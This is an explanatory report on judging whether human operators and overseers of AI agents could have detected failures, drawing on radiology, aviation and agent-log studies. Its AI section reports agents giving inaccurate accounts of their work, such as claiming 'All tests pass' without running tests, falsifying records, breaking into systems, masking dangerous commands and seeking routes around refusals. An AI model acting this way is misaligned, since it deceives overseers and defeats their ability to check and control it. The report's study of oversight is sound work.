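The rate of harmless warnings can be uncertain too. If investigators examine 100 harmless runs and find the warning in two, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The share of warnings that precede a failure could then be from 0.3 to 7 per cent, even if the other figures are right.

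How often an operator should have checked depends on costs and the expected failure rate. Suppose a failure happens on average once in 100 hours and leaves a 25-second window in which a look would help. If p is 0.8, one look in 18,000 will catch a failure. If a failure costs $9,000, each look is worth 50 cents on average. If failures happen only once in 1,000 hours, each look is worth 5 cents. An operator who loses 10 cents' worth of other work with every look should keep checking in the first job but has little reason to in the second. Infrequent looks could therefore be evidence of complacency in the first job but be reasonable in the second.

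Bagheri and Jamieson's model gave the same optimal strategy however reliable the automation was. That probably reflects their task and the penalties they assigned, since in this example a tenfold change in the failure rate reverses the answer. The relevant failure rate is the one a well-informed operator could have expected before the accident, which may be lower than the rate investigators would estimate afterwards.

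### What counts as detectable

How probable detection must be for a failure to count as detectable depends on what investigators are asking. If they want to know whether normal checking would more likely than not have caught the failure, the threshold is 50 per cent. That is too low for criticising an individual, because nearly half of diligent operators might have missed the same cue. Engineers who rely on a person as the last safeguard against a fatal accident may need a chance well above 99 per cent. Nobody can reasonably demand 100 per cent. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible.

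For findings about an operator, a workable convention is to call a failure "detectable under normal checking" if the chance that such checking would have caught it was at least 90 per cent, and "not detectable in practice" if the chance was below 10 per cent. Between those figures, the report should give the number without a label. The 90 per cent threshold is a judgement about fairness, and even at that level one careful person in ten would have missed the cue. Investigators should choose the thresholds before they do the calculation, so that they can't pick ones that support the conclusion they already favour.

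They should also calculate the chance for a range of plausible input values. The table shows the results of changing one input of the worked example at a time, and then all four together.

| Input | Less favourable value | Chance | More favourable value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time visible (40 s) | 35 s | 27% | 45 s | 40% |
| Time to act (15 s) | 20 s | 27% | 10 s | 40% |
| Checking interval (60 s) | 90 s | 22% | 40 s | 50% |
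| Recognition (0.8) | 0.6 | 25% | 0.9 | 38% |
| All four together | | 10% | | 79% |

Fairly modest uncertainty about each input puts the chance of detection anywhere from 10 to 79 per cent. The extremes are unlikely because they require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If every value within the input ranges is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, about nine in ten combinations give a chance between roughly 18 and 48 per cent. An investigator could reasonably report that normal checking would probably have missed this cue, but not that the cue was undetectable.

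The finding would be firmer if the cue had stayed up for two minutes. With the same 15 seconds to act, the window would be 105 seconds. That is longer than any interval in the table, so a normal checker would always have looked in time, and the result would depend only on p, the chance of recognizing the cue. The failure would count as detectable under normal checking if p were 0.95, but not if it were 0.8, unless a second look gave the operator a real second chance to recognize the cue.

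The chance can also be low because normal practice is poor. If everyone in a control room looks at a display only every ten minutes, the chance of catching the 40-second cue is about 3 per cent, and an operator who missed it did nothing unusual. Checking every minute would have raised the chance to 33 per cent. If the costs justified checking that often, investigators should turn to whoever set the workload and let ten minutes become normal.

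## Replaying the situation to people who do not know the outcome

The hardest number to estimate in the detection formula is the chance that someone who looks at a cue will recognise it. Investigators can avoid estimating it by replaying the situation to people who do the same job. They present the same information at the same pace, without revealing the outcome, and count how many people catch the failure. If 3 out of 12 do, the estimated chance of detection is 25 per cent. If the replay is close enough to the real job, this figure covers how often people look, what they recognise and whether they act in time.

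### Designing a replay

The participants need training and experience comparable to the operator's, and a handful is not enough, because people in the same profession differ widely. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five experienced radiologists read earlier breast scans of 91 women whose cancer was found at the next screening. One radiologist marked something in 16 of the scans and another in 45, so an investigator who consulted only one radiologist could have got very different results depending on which one they chose.

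Participants should start with only what the operator knew. Even the wording of the task can reveal too much. In *Reporting instructions significantly impact false positive rates when reading chest radiographs* (2016), radiologists who were told to search for lung nodules raised more false alarms but made no more correct detections. An instruction can also narrow the search, as it did for the radiologists who missed a large breast mass while checking for lung cancer.

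The number of harmless cases matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six.

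The setting and the frequency of cancer changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Either way, people probably do better when they know they are being tested than they do at work. A low detection rate in a test is therefore strong evidence that the failure was hard to catch, but a high rate is weaker evidence that an operator would have caught it on an ordinary shift.

Investigators also need to reproduce the workload, including interruptions, following the timeline. If the operator took a phone call 20 seconds before the alarm, each participant should get a call at that point. At Three Mile Island the alarm printer fell minutes behind, so handing participants the complete printout would give them a much easier task than the operators had.

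The failure in the replay should already be under way or begin without announcement, as it did for the operator. Lobos (2019) describes two hospital simulations based on real incidents. In one, staff had to detect a drug infusion error that had already occurred.

### Rereading scans

Radiology suits this method unusually well because the original image survives, so nobody has to reconstruct what was on the screen. Studies usually use interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two routine screenings, after radiologists judged the previous scan clear. Reviewers re-examine that scan to decide whether the cancer was visible.

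Whether reviewers judge a failure detectable depends heavily on whether they know the outcome. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed the scans of 231 interval cancers from the Norwegian screening programme. Reading individually without knowing the outcome, they classified 46 (20 per cent) as missed. When they knew the outcome, they classified 83 (36 per cent) as missed, including at least 37 that the blinded review had not counted.

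*Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma* (Harvey, 1993) found a similar gap among 73 patients. Blinded reviewers saw evidence of cancer on the earlier scans of 30 patients. Reviewers who had the later, diagnostic scan beside them saw it in another 25. In most of those 25, the only sign was an area that looked denser than the matching area of the other breast. Harvey concluded that failing to detect something visible in retrospect is not necessarily negligent.

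Even the same person can reach opposite conclusions about the same scan. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, looked at 85 cases where a radiologist had passed a scan as clear and later saw it again in a review. In 53 of them, the radiologist now wanted to recall the patient. Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain these reversals. However, the review had already classed these cancers as visible, at least with hindsight, so the proportion would be lower among interval cancers in general.

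Knowing the outcome can increase false alarms as well as correct detections. Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, showed 12 radiologists the same 40 chest X-rays twice, two weeks apart. The second time, they told the radiologists that every patient had later been found to have a lung tumour, and named the part of the lung. In fact only 20 of the images were abnormal. The radiologists located more of the real nodules, but they also raised more false alarms in the part of the lung they had been told about. An expert witness who knows where the tumour appeared is in much the same position as the radiologists at the second reading.

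Jurors are in a worse position. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a colleague once someone has pointed out an abnormality and the jury can see it.

Hiding the outcome does not stop readers from knowing that they are being tested. In the Norwegian review, the interval cancers were mixed with 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases, so nearly half the cases were cancers, compared with about 0.3 per cent in ordinary screening. In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) removed that clue by disguising old scans as current ones and adding them to three radiologists' daily work, with never more than one interval cancer a day. The radiologists caught 3 of the 21 cancers, whereas readers in a standard review, who knew it was a review, had caught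 6. This is about as close to a true replay as anyone is likely to get, although the two results differed by only three cancers.

A detection count also means little without a count of false alarms. In the study by Moshina and colleagues, at least two of the five blinded radiologists marked something on 43 per cent of the scans that preceded a cancer and on 48 per cent of the scans of women who stayed healthy. The threshold was low, since a mark could mean "probably benign", and marks at that threshold did not distinguish the two groups. When the same radiologists met to review the cancer cases knowing the outcome, they classed only 19 per cent as missed, because they now required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer. Investigators therefore have to decide in advance what counts as a detection, so that a participant who says "something looks odd" about every screen is not credited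 with one.

The person who scores the answers can reintroduce hindsight. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites an algorithm that found 69.6 per cent of the abnormalities on chest X-rays when experts had marked them with the help of a more detailed CT scan, and 82.7 per cent when experts had marked them from the X-rays alone. The CT scan had led the experts to mark very faint abnormalities. An operator's failure can look worse for the same reason if the list of cues came from someone who had already read the accident report.

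When a fully blinded review is impractical, reviewers can still examine the evidence available at the time before they see what came later. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each screening scan before they saw the diagnostic one. At that point they knew that a cancer had followed, but not where it was.

### Flying the emergency again

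Investigators replaying an emergency have to reproduce time as well as information because, unlike a scan being read by a radiologist, the situation gets worse while people think.

After US Airways Flight 1549 hit geese and lost almost all thrust from both engines, its captain landed on the Hudson River. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* describes how investigators tested whether he could have reached a runway instead. In April 2009 they ran simulations at Airbus in Toulouse, matching the wind, temperature, weight and flight path as closely as they could. The pilots were fully briefed beforehand. In eight of 15 usable runs, they turned immediately towards an airport and landed successfully. They succeeded in five of seven attempts at one LaGuardia runway, two of six at another, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey.

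Only one run included the 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and it failed. The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river had offered the best chance of survival.

The allowance of 35 seconds is reasonable. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the strike and called for a checklist five seconds later, but about a minute passed before the crew realized they might not reach an airport. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because nothing in the cockpit could show him that they were beyond restarting.

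One failed run is very weak evidence by itself. Even if half of all delayed returns would succeed, a single attempt would fail half the time. The conclusion is convincing because the aircraft fell from its highest point of about 3,060 feet to about 1,650 feet in 40 seconds, and even an immediate turn had worked in only about half the runs.

The simulations tested the condition "in time to act on". They did not test whether a crew would notice the failure, since that was never in doubt. They also could not show how fast a surprised crew would respond, because that requires participants who do not know what is coming. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies took the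 form they had practised, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form.

The pilots were also slower to respond when surprised, according to the summary of the experiment in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more severely startled by a simulated event took longer to respond to a separate listening task. A reaction time measured with briefed pilots is therefore probably too short for judging a real crew.

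Investigators can hide the emergency among routine flights, but they can't easily hide the simulator, where pilots tend to expect trouble.

### Asking colleagues what they would have done

Asking people is much easier than testing them. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, recommends a substitution test devised by Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the operator with someone in the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience, and asks whether that person would probably have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they appeared at the time. If not, blame has no useful role. Reason suggests also asking the operator's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same or something similar.

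Reason uses the test in a decision tree for judging unsafe acts, after questions about intended harm, drugs or alcohol, and deliberate rule-breaking. An operator who passes is blameless, though one with a history of unsafe acts may need training. An operator who fails is not automatically negligent, because the next question is whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains why the operator acted differently from peers.

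Johnston's version of the test concerns what a replacement would probably do, while the version put to peers requires them to be sure. A pilot who would catch a particular failure nine times out of ten could not be sure of catching it, so would honestly have to excuse the operator, even though the failure was detectable under normal checking by the 90 per cent convention.

Peers who know the outcome also have to imagine not knowing it, which Fischhoff's students could not do. They may find it too easy to imagine a better response. *Counterfactual thinking about accidents* argues that when people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to change what somebody did and overlook the technology and the organisation. Sympathy for a colleague may have the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the answers which influence was stronger.

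Woods's proposal to show practitioners the evidence from a single moment avoids much of this. If the investigator stops the material before the outcome and asks "What would you do now?", they make their own decision instead of judging the operator's. Not asking specifically about the suspicious reading also helps, since the question would tell them which reading matters.

### Animations that make a cue too plain

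When no original recording exists, investigators may have to reconstruct the scene for participants or a court. An animator has to choose a viewpoint, a brightness and a speed, and usually leaves out whatever nobody recorded. An animation of the Royal Majesty's bridge could fill the screen with the satellite receiver, which would make the easily overlooked "SOL" code obvious.

The animator normally knows the outcome too, which can affect how visible the cue looks to them. Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Visual Hindsight Bias on Radiologist Perception*, gave 16 radiologists blurred chest X-rays, each with one nodule. The radiologists reduced the blur until they found the nodule, then increased it until the nodule disappeared. Once they knew about a nodule, they could see it at levels of blur that had hidden it before. The effect was greater for faint nodules, and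 experience made no significant difference. An animator who adjusts a warning light until it looks about right could easily make it too bright for the same reason.

When Chen and colleagues explained the bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant. This is more encouraging than Woods and Cook's view that warnings do not eliminate the bias. But the radiologists had already done the exercise once, and their memory of it could have narrowed the difference by making the nodules easier to find.

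Basing a reconstruction on measurements is safer than relying on warnings. Investigators can set the brightness from readings taken on the real equipment, keep the operator's viewpoint, run the scene at its true speed and leave out arrows and labels. A reconstruction can also err in the operator's favour, as the dark video from Tempe did.

### Reporting a small sample

If 3 of 12 operators detect the failure in a replay, the report should give the count, the proportion and a confidence interval, as in "3 of 12 (25 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 57 per cent)". The interval is wide because 12 people are a small sample of everyone who might have been on duty.

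If each participant independently has the same chance *r* of detecting the failure, the chance that exactly 3 of 12 will do so is:

220 × *r*³ × (1 − *r*)⁹

Here 220 is the number of ways to choose 3 people from 12. The lower end of the interval is the value of *r* at which 3 or more detections would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer detections would occur 2.5 per cent of the time.

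This result rules out calling the failure detectable under normal checking, since a true detection rate of 90 per cent would almost never produce so few detections. It doesn't settle whether normal checking would more likely than not have caught the failure, because with a true rate of 50 per cent, 3 or fewer of 12 participants would still detect it about 7 per cent of the time. The failure could also have been undetectable in practice, since a true rate of 10 per cent would produce 3 or more detections about 11 per cent of the time. The replay result would be consistent with the 33 per cent calculated for the 40-second cue, but would add little support for it.

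| Detections among 12 participants | Proportion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 26% |
| 3 | 25% | 5 to 57% |
| 6 | 50% | 21 to 79% |
| 9 | 75% | 43 to 95% |
| 12 | 100% | 74 to 100% |

Even if all 12 participants catch the failure, the interval extends down to 74 per cent, so the test can't establish a detection rate of 90 per cent. That would take 36 participants with no misses, and showing that the rate is below 10 per cent would take 36 with no detections. Quadrupling the sample to 48 people only halves the interval's width, and 12 detections among them would still leave a range of 14 to 40 per cent. Few investigators can recruit 48 airline crews, but they can rerun an AI monitor on old logs as often as they like.

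The calculation counts independent participants, not runs. If four pilots each fly three times, the investigator has evidence from four people, and practice improves the later runs. Two pilots who work as a crew count as one participant.

A second group should go through the same session without the failure. If 3 of 12 people in that group also raise the alarm, the 3 detections in the first group may have come only from general suspicion.

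The confidence interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for participants expecting trouble. If the 12 operators knew they were in a test, the rate on an ordinary shift was probably below 25 per cent, but an investigator cannot say how far below without evidence from that job. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to collect that evidence for breast screening at one hospital.

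## What an overseer of AI agents is shown and what the logs keep

Investigators of the Air France 447 crash had to calculate where two green bars had been on a pilot's display. Someone investigating an AI agent has much better records of the machine, because the software that runs the agent usually stores every command with its time and result. Records of the overseer, the person responsible for checking, approving or stopping what the agent does, are often worse than those from a cockpit. The software may record that somebody pressed "Allow" at 15:20:14 but not what the request looked like.

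### The layers between an agent and its overseer

The activity log is the fullest record of what an agent did. It lists every tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. Few overseers could read it as it grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the material as dense, long, quickly produced and scattered across components that can change or disappear.

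Even the log can mislead an investigator. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, explains that when an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's actions are recorded in a separate transcript. The parent agent's instructions are labeled "user" in that transcript, so an investigator could easily mistake them for something a person typed. Agents can also falsify records, as some did in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

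An overseer often sees only a summary of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared what AI companies disclosed in March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw reasoning both on screen and to programmers using their APIs. Anthropic gave programmers the raw reasoning but showed a summary on screen. A reviewer who reads the raw reasoning might therefore find that the agent plainly stated what it was about to do, in text the overseer never saw.

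An approval request asks the overseer to allow or refuse an action, usually with little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Most show the raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but other people usually can't. Technical users can struggle too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

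The agent may also write the description that accompanies the command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a calm explanation can appear above a dangerous command, and that invisible characters can disguise the command. It recommends that the software put its own warning above the agent's words.

Sometimes the overseer is shown no approval request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that some coding tools let a user approve an action once or give broader permission for a whole session. If the overseer gave session-wide permission at nine o'clock, an action at noon may be authorised even though nobody saw it. Of the 290 problem reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, 80 involved users who had switched off approval requests, and 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information.

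Alerts are even more selective. Monitoring software raises one when an action matches a rule or its suspicion score passes a threshold, so the overseer is not alerted to an action that scores just below the threshold. An alert may also name the rule but omit the command that matched it.

Finally, the overseer can inspect the finished work, which for a coding agent is usually a list of changed lines. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a malicious tool or a bypassed approval can affect the result without appearing in that list.

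Several of these layers may share one screen. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for supervising long-running agents that has four main tabs and shows the agent's activity at several levels of detail. An investigator would need to know which tab was open, as with the pilots' map display at Cali.

### What the agent's own report leaves out

When a coding agent finishes, it writes a message describing what it did, and many overseers read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the activity logs of real developers' sessions. Their collection held 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They split each message into claims and matched these to logged actions, using fixed rules where possible and a language model for the rest.

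On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Both results mostly measure how short the reports are. Each claim could match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could cover at most 7 per cent of them. A reader who reconstructed four actions perfectly and added no others would score only 0.13. Overseers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. An investigator needs to know whether the report mentioned the few actions that could do lasting damage, such as deleting whole folders. Hard-to-reverse commands made up only 0.3 per cent of the tool calls.

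A short report also doesn't indicate that something went wrong. After adjusting for differences in length, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed its code than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types and calculated:

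repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's sequence that appears, in the same order, in the other record. Suppose the agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If its report lists all three steps, the whole report matches the plan (C = 1) and two thirds of it matches the log (C = 0.67). The repair score is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33.

The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Some of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated, because when every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and the score cannot be positive. The correlation probably overstates how much agents' reports drift towards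 their plans.

The individual cases are more convincing. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its log contained searches through the test files but no test run. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such command. A human coder checked 99 claims that the fixed rules could not settle and found support in the log for 36 of them. The language model had accepted 67 per cent of the same 99, so a reviewer should be cautious about using a model to check an agent's report.

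When an agent reports "All tests pass" without running any tests, it misleads the overseer as much as the valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators. An investigator should trace each claim about a result to the action that established it. If there was none, the claim gave the overseer false reassurance, and the investigator has to count that as part of what the overseer could see.

The logs in this study were incomplete too. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions contained any stored reasoning, and the typical entry was 40 characters long.

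### What researchers propose to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from methods used to investigate human error. They look for causes in how developers built the agent, in the circumstances of its use, and in failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The last four categories would also suit an overseer, but Ezell and colleagues apply them to the agent.

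To test these explanations, they want developers to keep complete activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. Incident reports would contain redacted versions, and investigators could ask for the rest. The logs would include text returned to the user, which would help reconstruct the screen, but they would not show whether that text was hidden behind a "details" button.

Investigators would also have to request the logs quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

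*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident should contain. The list includes changes to the agent's memory, the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, every message between agent and user, and the autonomy the agent was designed to have and actually exercised. A record of the autonomy it exercised could establish that a person approved an action, but the list has no field for how anything appeared on the overseer's screen.

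Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write about benchmark tests, not accidents. They divide the log into what the agent received, what it did at each step, and its final answer and grade. To show the value of this, they examined a customer-service test and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, so much of the agents' apparent failure was due to faults in the test.

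| Proposal | Purpose | Agent's activity | Overseer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Incidents that cause harm | Inputs, outputs, reasoning, tools, software changes | Text returned to the user, but not its appearance |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Security incidents | Reasoning, memory, tools, delegation, autonomy | Messages with the user, but not their appearance |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Benchmark tests | Inputs, every step, final answer, grading | Not covered |

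Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, because its instructions come from several places. It can also be hard to reconstruct what the overseer saw, because the overseer's screen combines the agent's text, the software's layout and the overseer's own settings.

Proposals for recording approvals come closer to capturing what the reviewer saw on screen. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats a human decision as evidence and would store who made it, when, with what authority, and what information the software presented. *Guarded Commits* (2026) would tie each approval to the evidence behind it, so that nobody can confuse what the reviewer examined with material that arrived later.

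A signed approval does not by itself show whether the person studied the request for ten minutes or clicked without reading it. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record of an agent's work, but its optional field for human reviewers holds only a login or an email address. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a signed approval as evidence only that the system recorded an approval, and even that assumes the approver's digital key was valid.

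### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. Most coding agents probably fall outside this category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the organisations that provide or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which fields to log for an agent's tool calls, and that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

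*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

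*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that an organisation could meet the logging duty and still be unable to show that oversight was possible. For example, the log entry "Approved, 15:20:14" does not show whether the overseer had the information needed to refuse. The Act does not explicitly require a copy of what the overseer saw on screen, but an organisation has good reason to keep one if it wants to prove its overseers could do their job.

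### What a review needs from the human side

A useful record of an approval would contain:

- the exact request as it appeared, including any text cut off at the edge of the window
- whether the overseer expanded the details, and how far they scrolled
- when the request appeared, when the overseer answered it, and whether its window was in front in between
- which other requests were open, and how many the overseer had answered in the past hour
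- the version of the interface, the device and the overseer's settings

The time a request appeared on the overseer's screen is easily confused with the time the agent made it. If a request waited six minutes behind others, the overseer might have answered it four seconds after it appeared. But if the log kept only the times when the agent made the request and the overseer answered it, it would look as if the overseer had considered the request for about six minutes.

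A record of the other open requests matters because the overseer may have been comparing them, or may have meant to click on a different one. Recording the interface version lets an investigator regenerate the display from stored text, which takes far less space than a video.

Researchers already keep records like these for experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides the exact wording and display timing that participants saw, and reports a check that everyone's data came from consistent versions of the software. A company that builds approval requests has all of this information when it displays them.

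Records from ordinary days would also provide a standard for normal checking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how many requests each reviewer approves per hour and how long each request stays open. It also suggests adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If reviewers need 60 seconds per request but have only 20, a company can see the problem before any accident.

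### GazeAIDE and the cost to privacy

None of these records shows where the overseer looked. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines of code or text a developer is looking at. Each time the developer's gaze lands on a line, the prototype stores the timing, the displayed text and, where available, the document version. A researcher can replay what was on the screen even after the file has changed.

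A record of where operators looked, combined with the text displayed to them, would have supplied what the Vincennes tapes lacked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combined gaze data with interaction logs to study people overseeing an agent.

GazeAIDE cannot yet settle a dispute about an individual, though. The user calibrates it by looking at nine points, and it then measures its error on five more, but Albarazi and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well it identifies the lines a person looks at during natural reading. They describe a visit as an estimate of exposure, not of understanding. The tool covers only the code editor and its own viewer, so an approval request in a separate window would need another recorder.

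Keeping these records poses a considerable privacy risk. GazeAIDE's task recordings contain no camera video and stay on the user's computer by default, but they may still include confidential code, private conversations and a detailed history of how someone reads. An employer could use that history to rank staff by reading speed. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might cause an incident in the hope that the resulting report will reveal secrets.

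Organisations can reduce these risks by keeping full records for a short time, or longer after an incident, and limiting who may read them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving users, developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record. Collecting less is the strongest protection. Investigators can often answer their question without gaze data, using a record of approval requests and clicks that covers a small part of someone's working day. Eye tracking is better suited to replays with volunteers.

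### A review procedure

Reviewers can use the six detectability conditions as a checklist. Before starting, they should name the cue they think the overseer missed, the harm that followed, and the last moment the overseer could have prevented it. They should also decide whose behaviour will be the standard for normal checking.

1. Presented. Regenerate the screen from the stored request and the right interface version. Check whether the software showed a request at all or relied on an earlier permission.
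2. Within reach. Count the steps needed to reach the cue, using the overseer's own device and permissions. A file list that opens on a desktop computer may not open on a phone.
3. Distinguishable. Put the request beside the harmless ones from the same day and look for a visible difference.
4. Looked at. Compare the time the request was open with the time needed to read it. Check which details the overseer opened, and whether they had seen the same material elsewhere.
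5. Understood. Ask what the overseer knew about the files or systems involved, then show the same screen to colleagues who do not know the outcome.
6. In time to act. Work out how long the overseer had to decide, and whether refusing would have prevented the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal.

For each condition, the reviewer records "met", "not met" or "unknown", with the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats a claim as undecidable when required evidence is missing, unless the surviving records already contradict it. The same rule should apply here, so if nobody stored the layout of the request, the reviewer can't assume that the overseer saw everything in the log.

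The last step is to estimate how often normal checking would have caught the problem, from ordinary records, planted errors or a replay.

### "Run cleanup script"

Suppose a developer supervises several coding agents while also writing code, and receives 37 requests in one hour. One of them, at 15:20:10, reads "Run cleanup script" and has buttons marked "Allow" and "Deny". The developer presses "Allow" four seconds later. The script deletes 40 files, including the only copy of a customer's invoices.

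The file list was three clicks away on the developer's screen, but the activity log shows all 40 file names just above the words "approved by user". Anyone reading the log afterwards will spot the invoices and may conclude that the developer approved their deletion.

The cue is the name of the invoice file. The request did not show it, but the developer could have found it by opening the list, which they had permission to do. The request was indistinguishable from others that day, several of which had the same three words and were harmless. The word "cleanup" suggests that something will be deleted, but not that it is valuable.

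The developer almost certainly did not read the list in those four seconds. The interface recorded no clicks on the details, and reading the list would have taken about 13 seconds: 3 to open it and 10 to read 40 names at four a second. The reviewer still has to check whether the developer had read the script earlier in the code editor. Somebody also has to ask the developer, and test their colleagues, to find out whether the developer would have recognised the file name as important.

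Time is the hardest condition to judge. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that four of the five agent programs tested wait indefinitely for an answer. If this one did too, the software did not force the developer to decide in four seconds. The developer received 37 requests in an hour, an average of one every 97 seconds. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, checking all 37 would take almost 28 minutes. A full-time overseer could manage that, but someone whose employer also expects a full hour of programming could not.

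Suppose records from ordinary days show that the developer's colleagues opened the file list for 6 of 200 similar requests, or 3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 6 per cent, if the requests are independent). Even if everyone who opened the list would have recognised the invoices, normal checking would have caught the problem no more than about 6 per cent of the time. That is below the 10 per cent threshold for "not detectable in practice", so the reviewer should not report that the developer failed to notice the invoices.

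The report should state that the request did not show which files the script would delete, that the developer could have opened the list but did not, and that colleagues hardly ever opened it either. It should then address why the company relied on a check that almost nobody made. If the request had read "Delete 40 files, including 1 with no backup", four seconds would have been enough to read it, and the developer's approval would be much harder to explain.

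## Experiments on what people notice when they supervise AI agents

The review of the cleanup script went in the developer's favour because the reviewers had records of how colleagues had handled 200 similar requests. Few organisations keep such records. Without them, anyone who claims that an overseer should have noticed a fault needs measurements of how often people notice faults of that kind. Radiologists have had such measurements for decades. Researchers began publishing them for AI agents in 2026, although *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had already studied people overseeing agents on manipulative websites.

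### Defects that pass the checks

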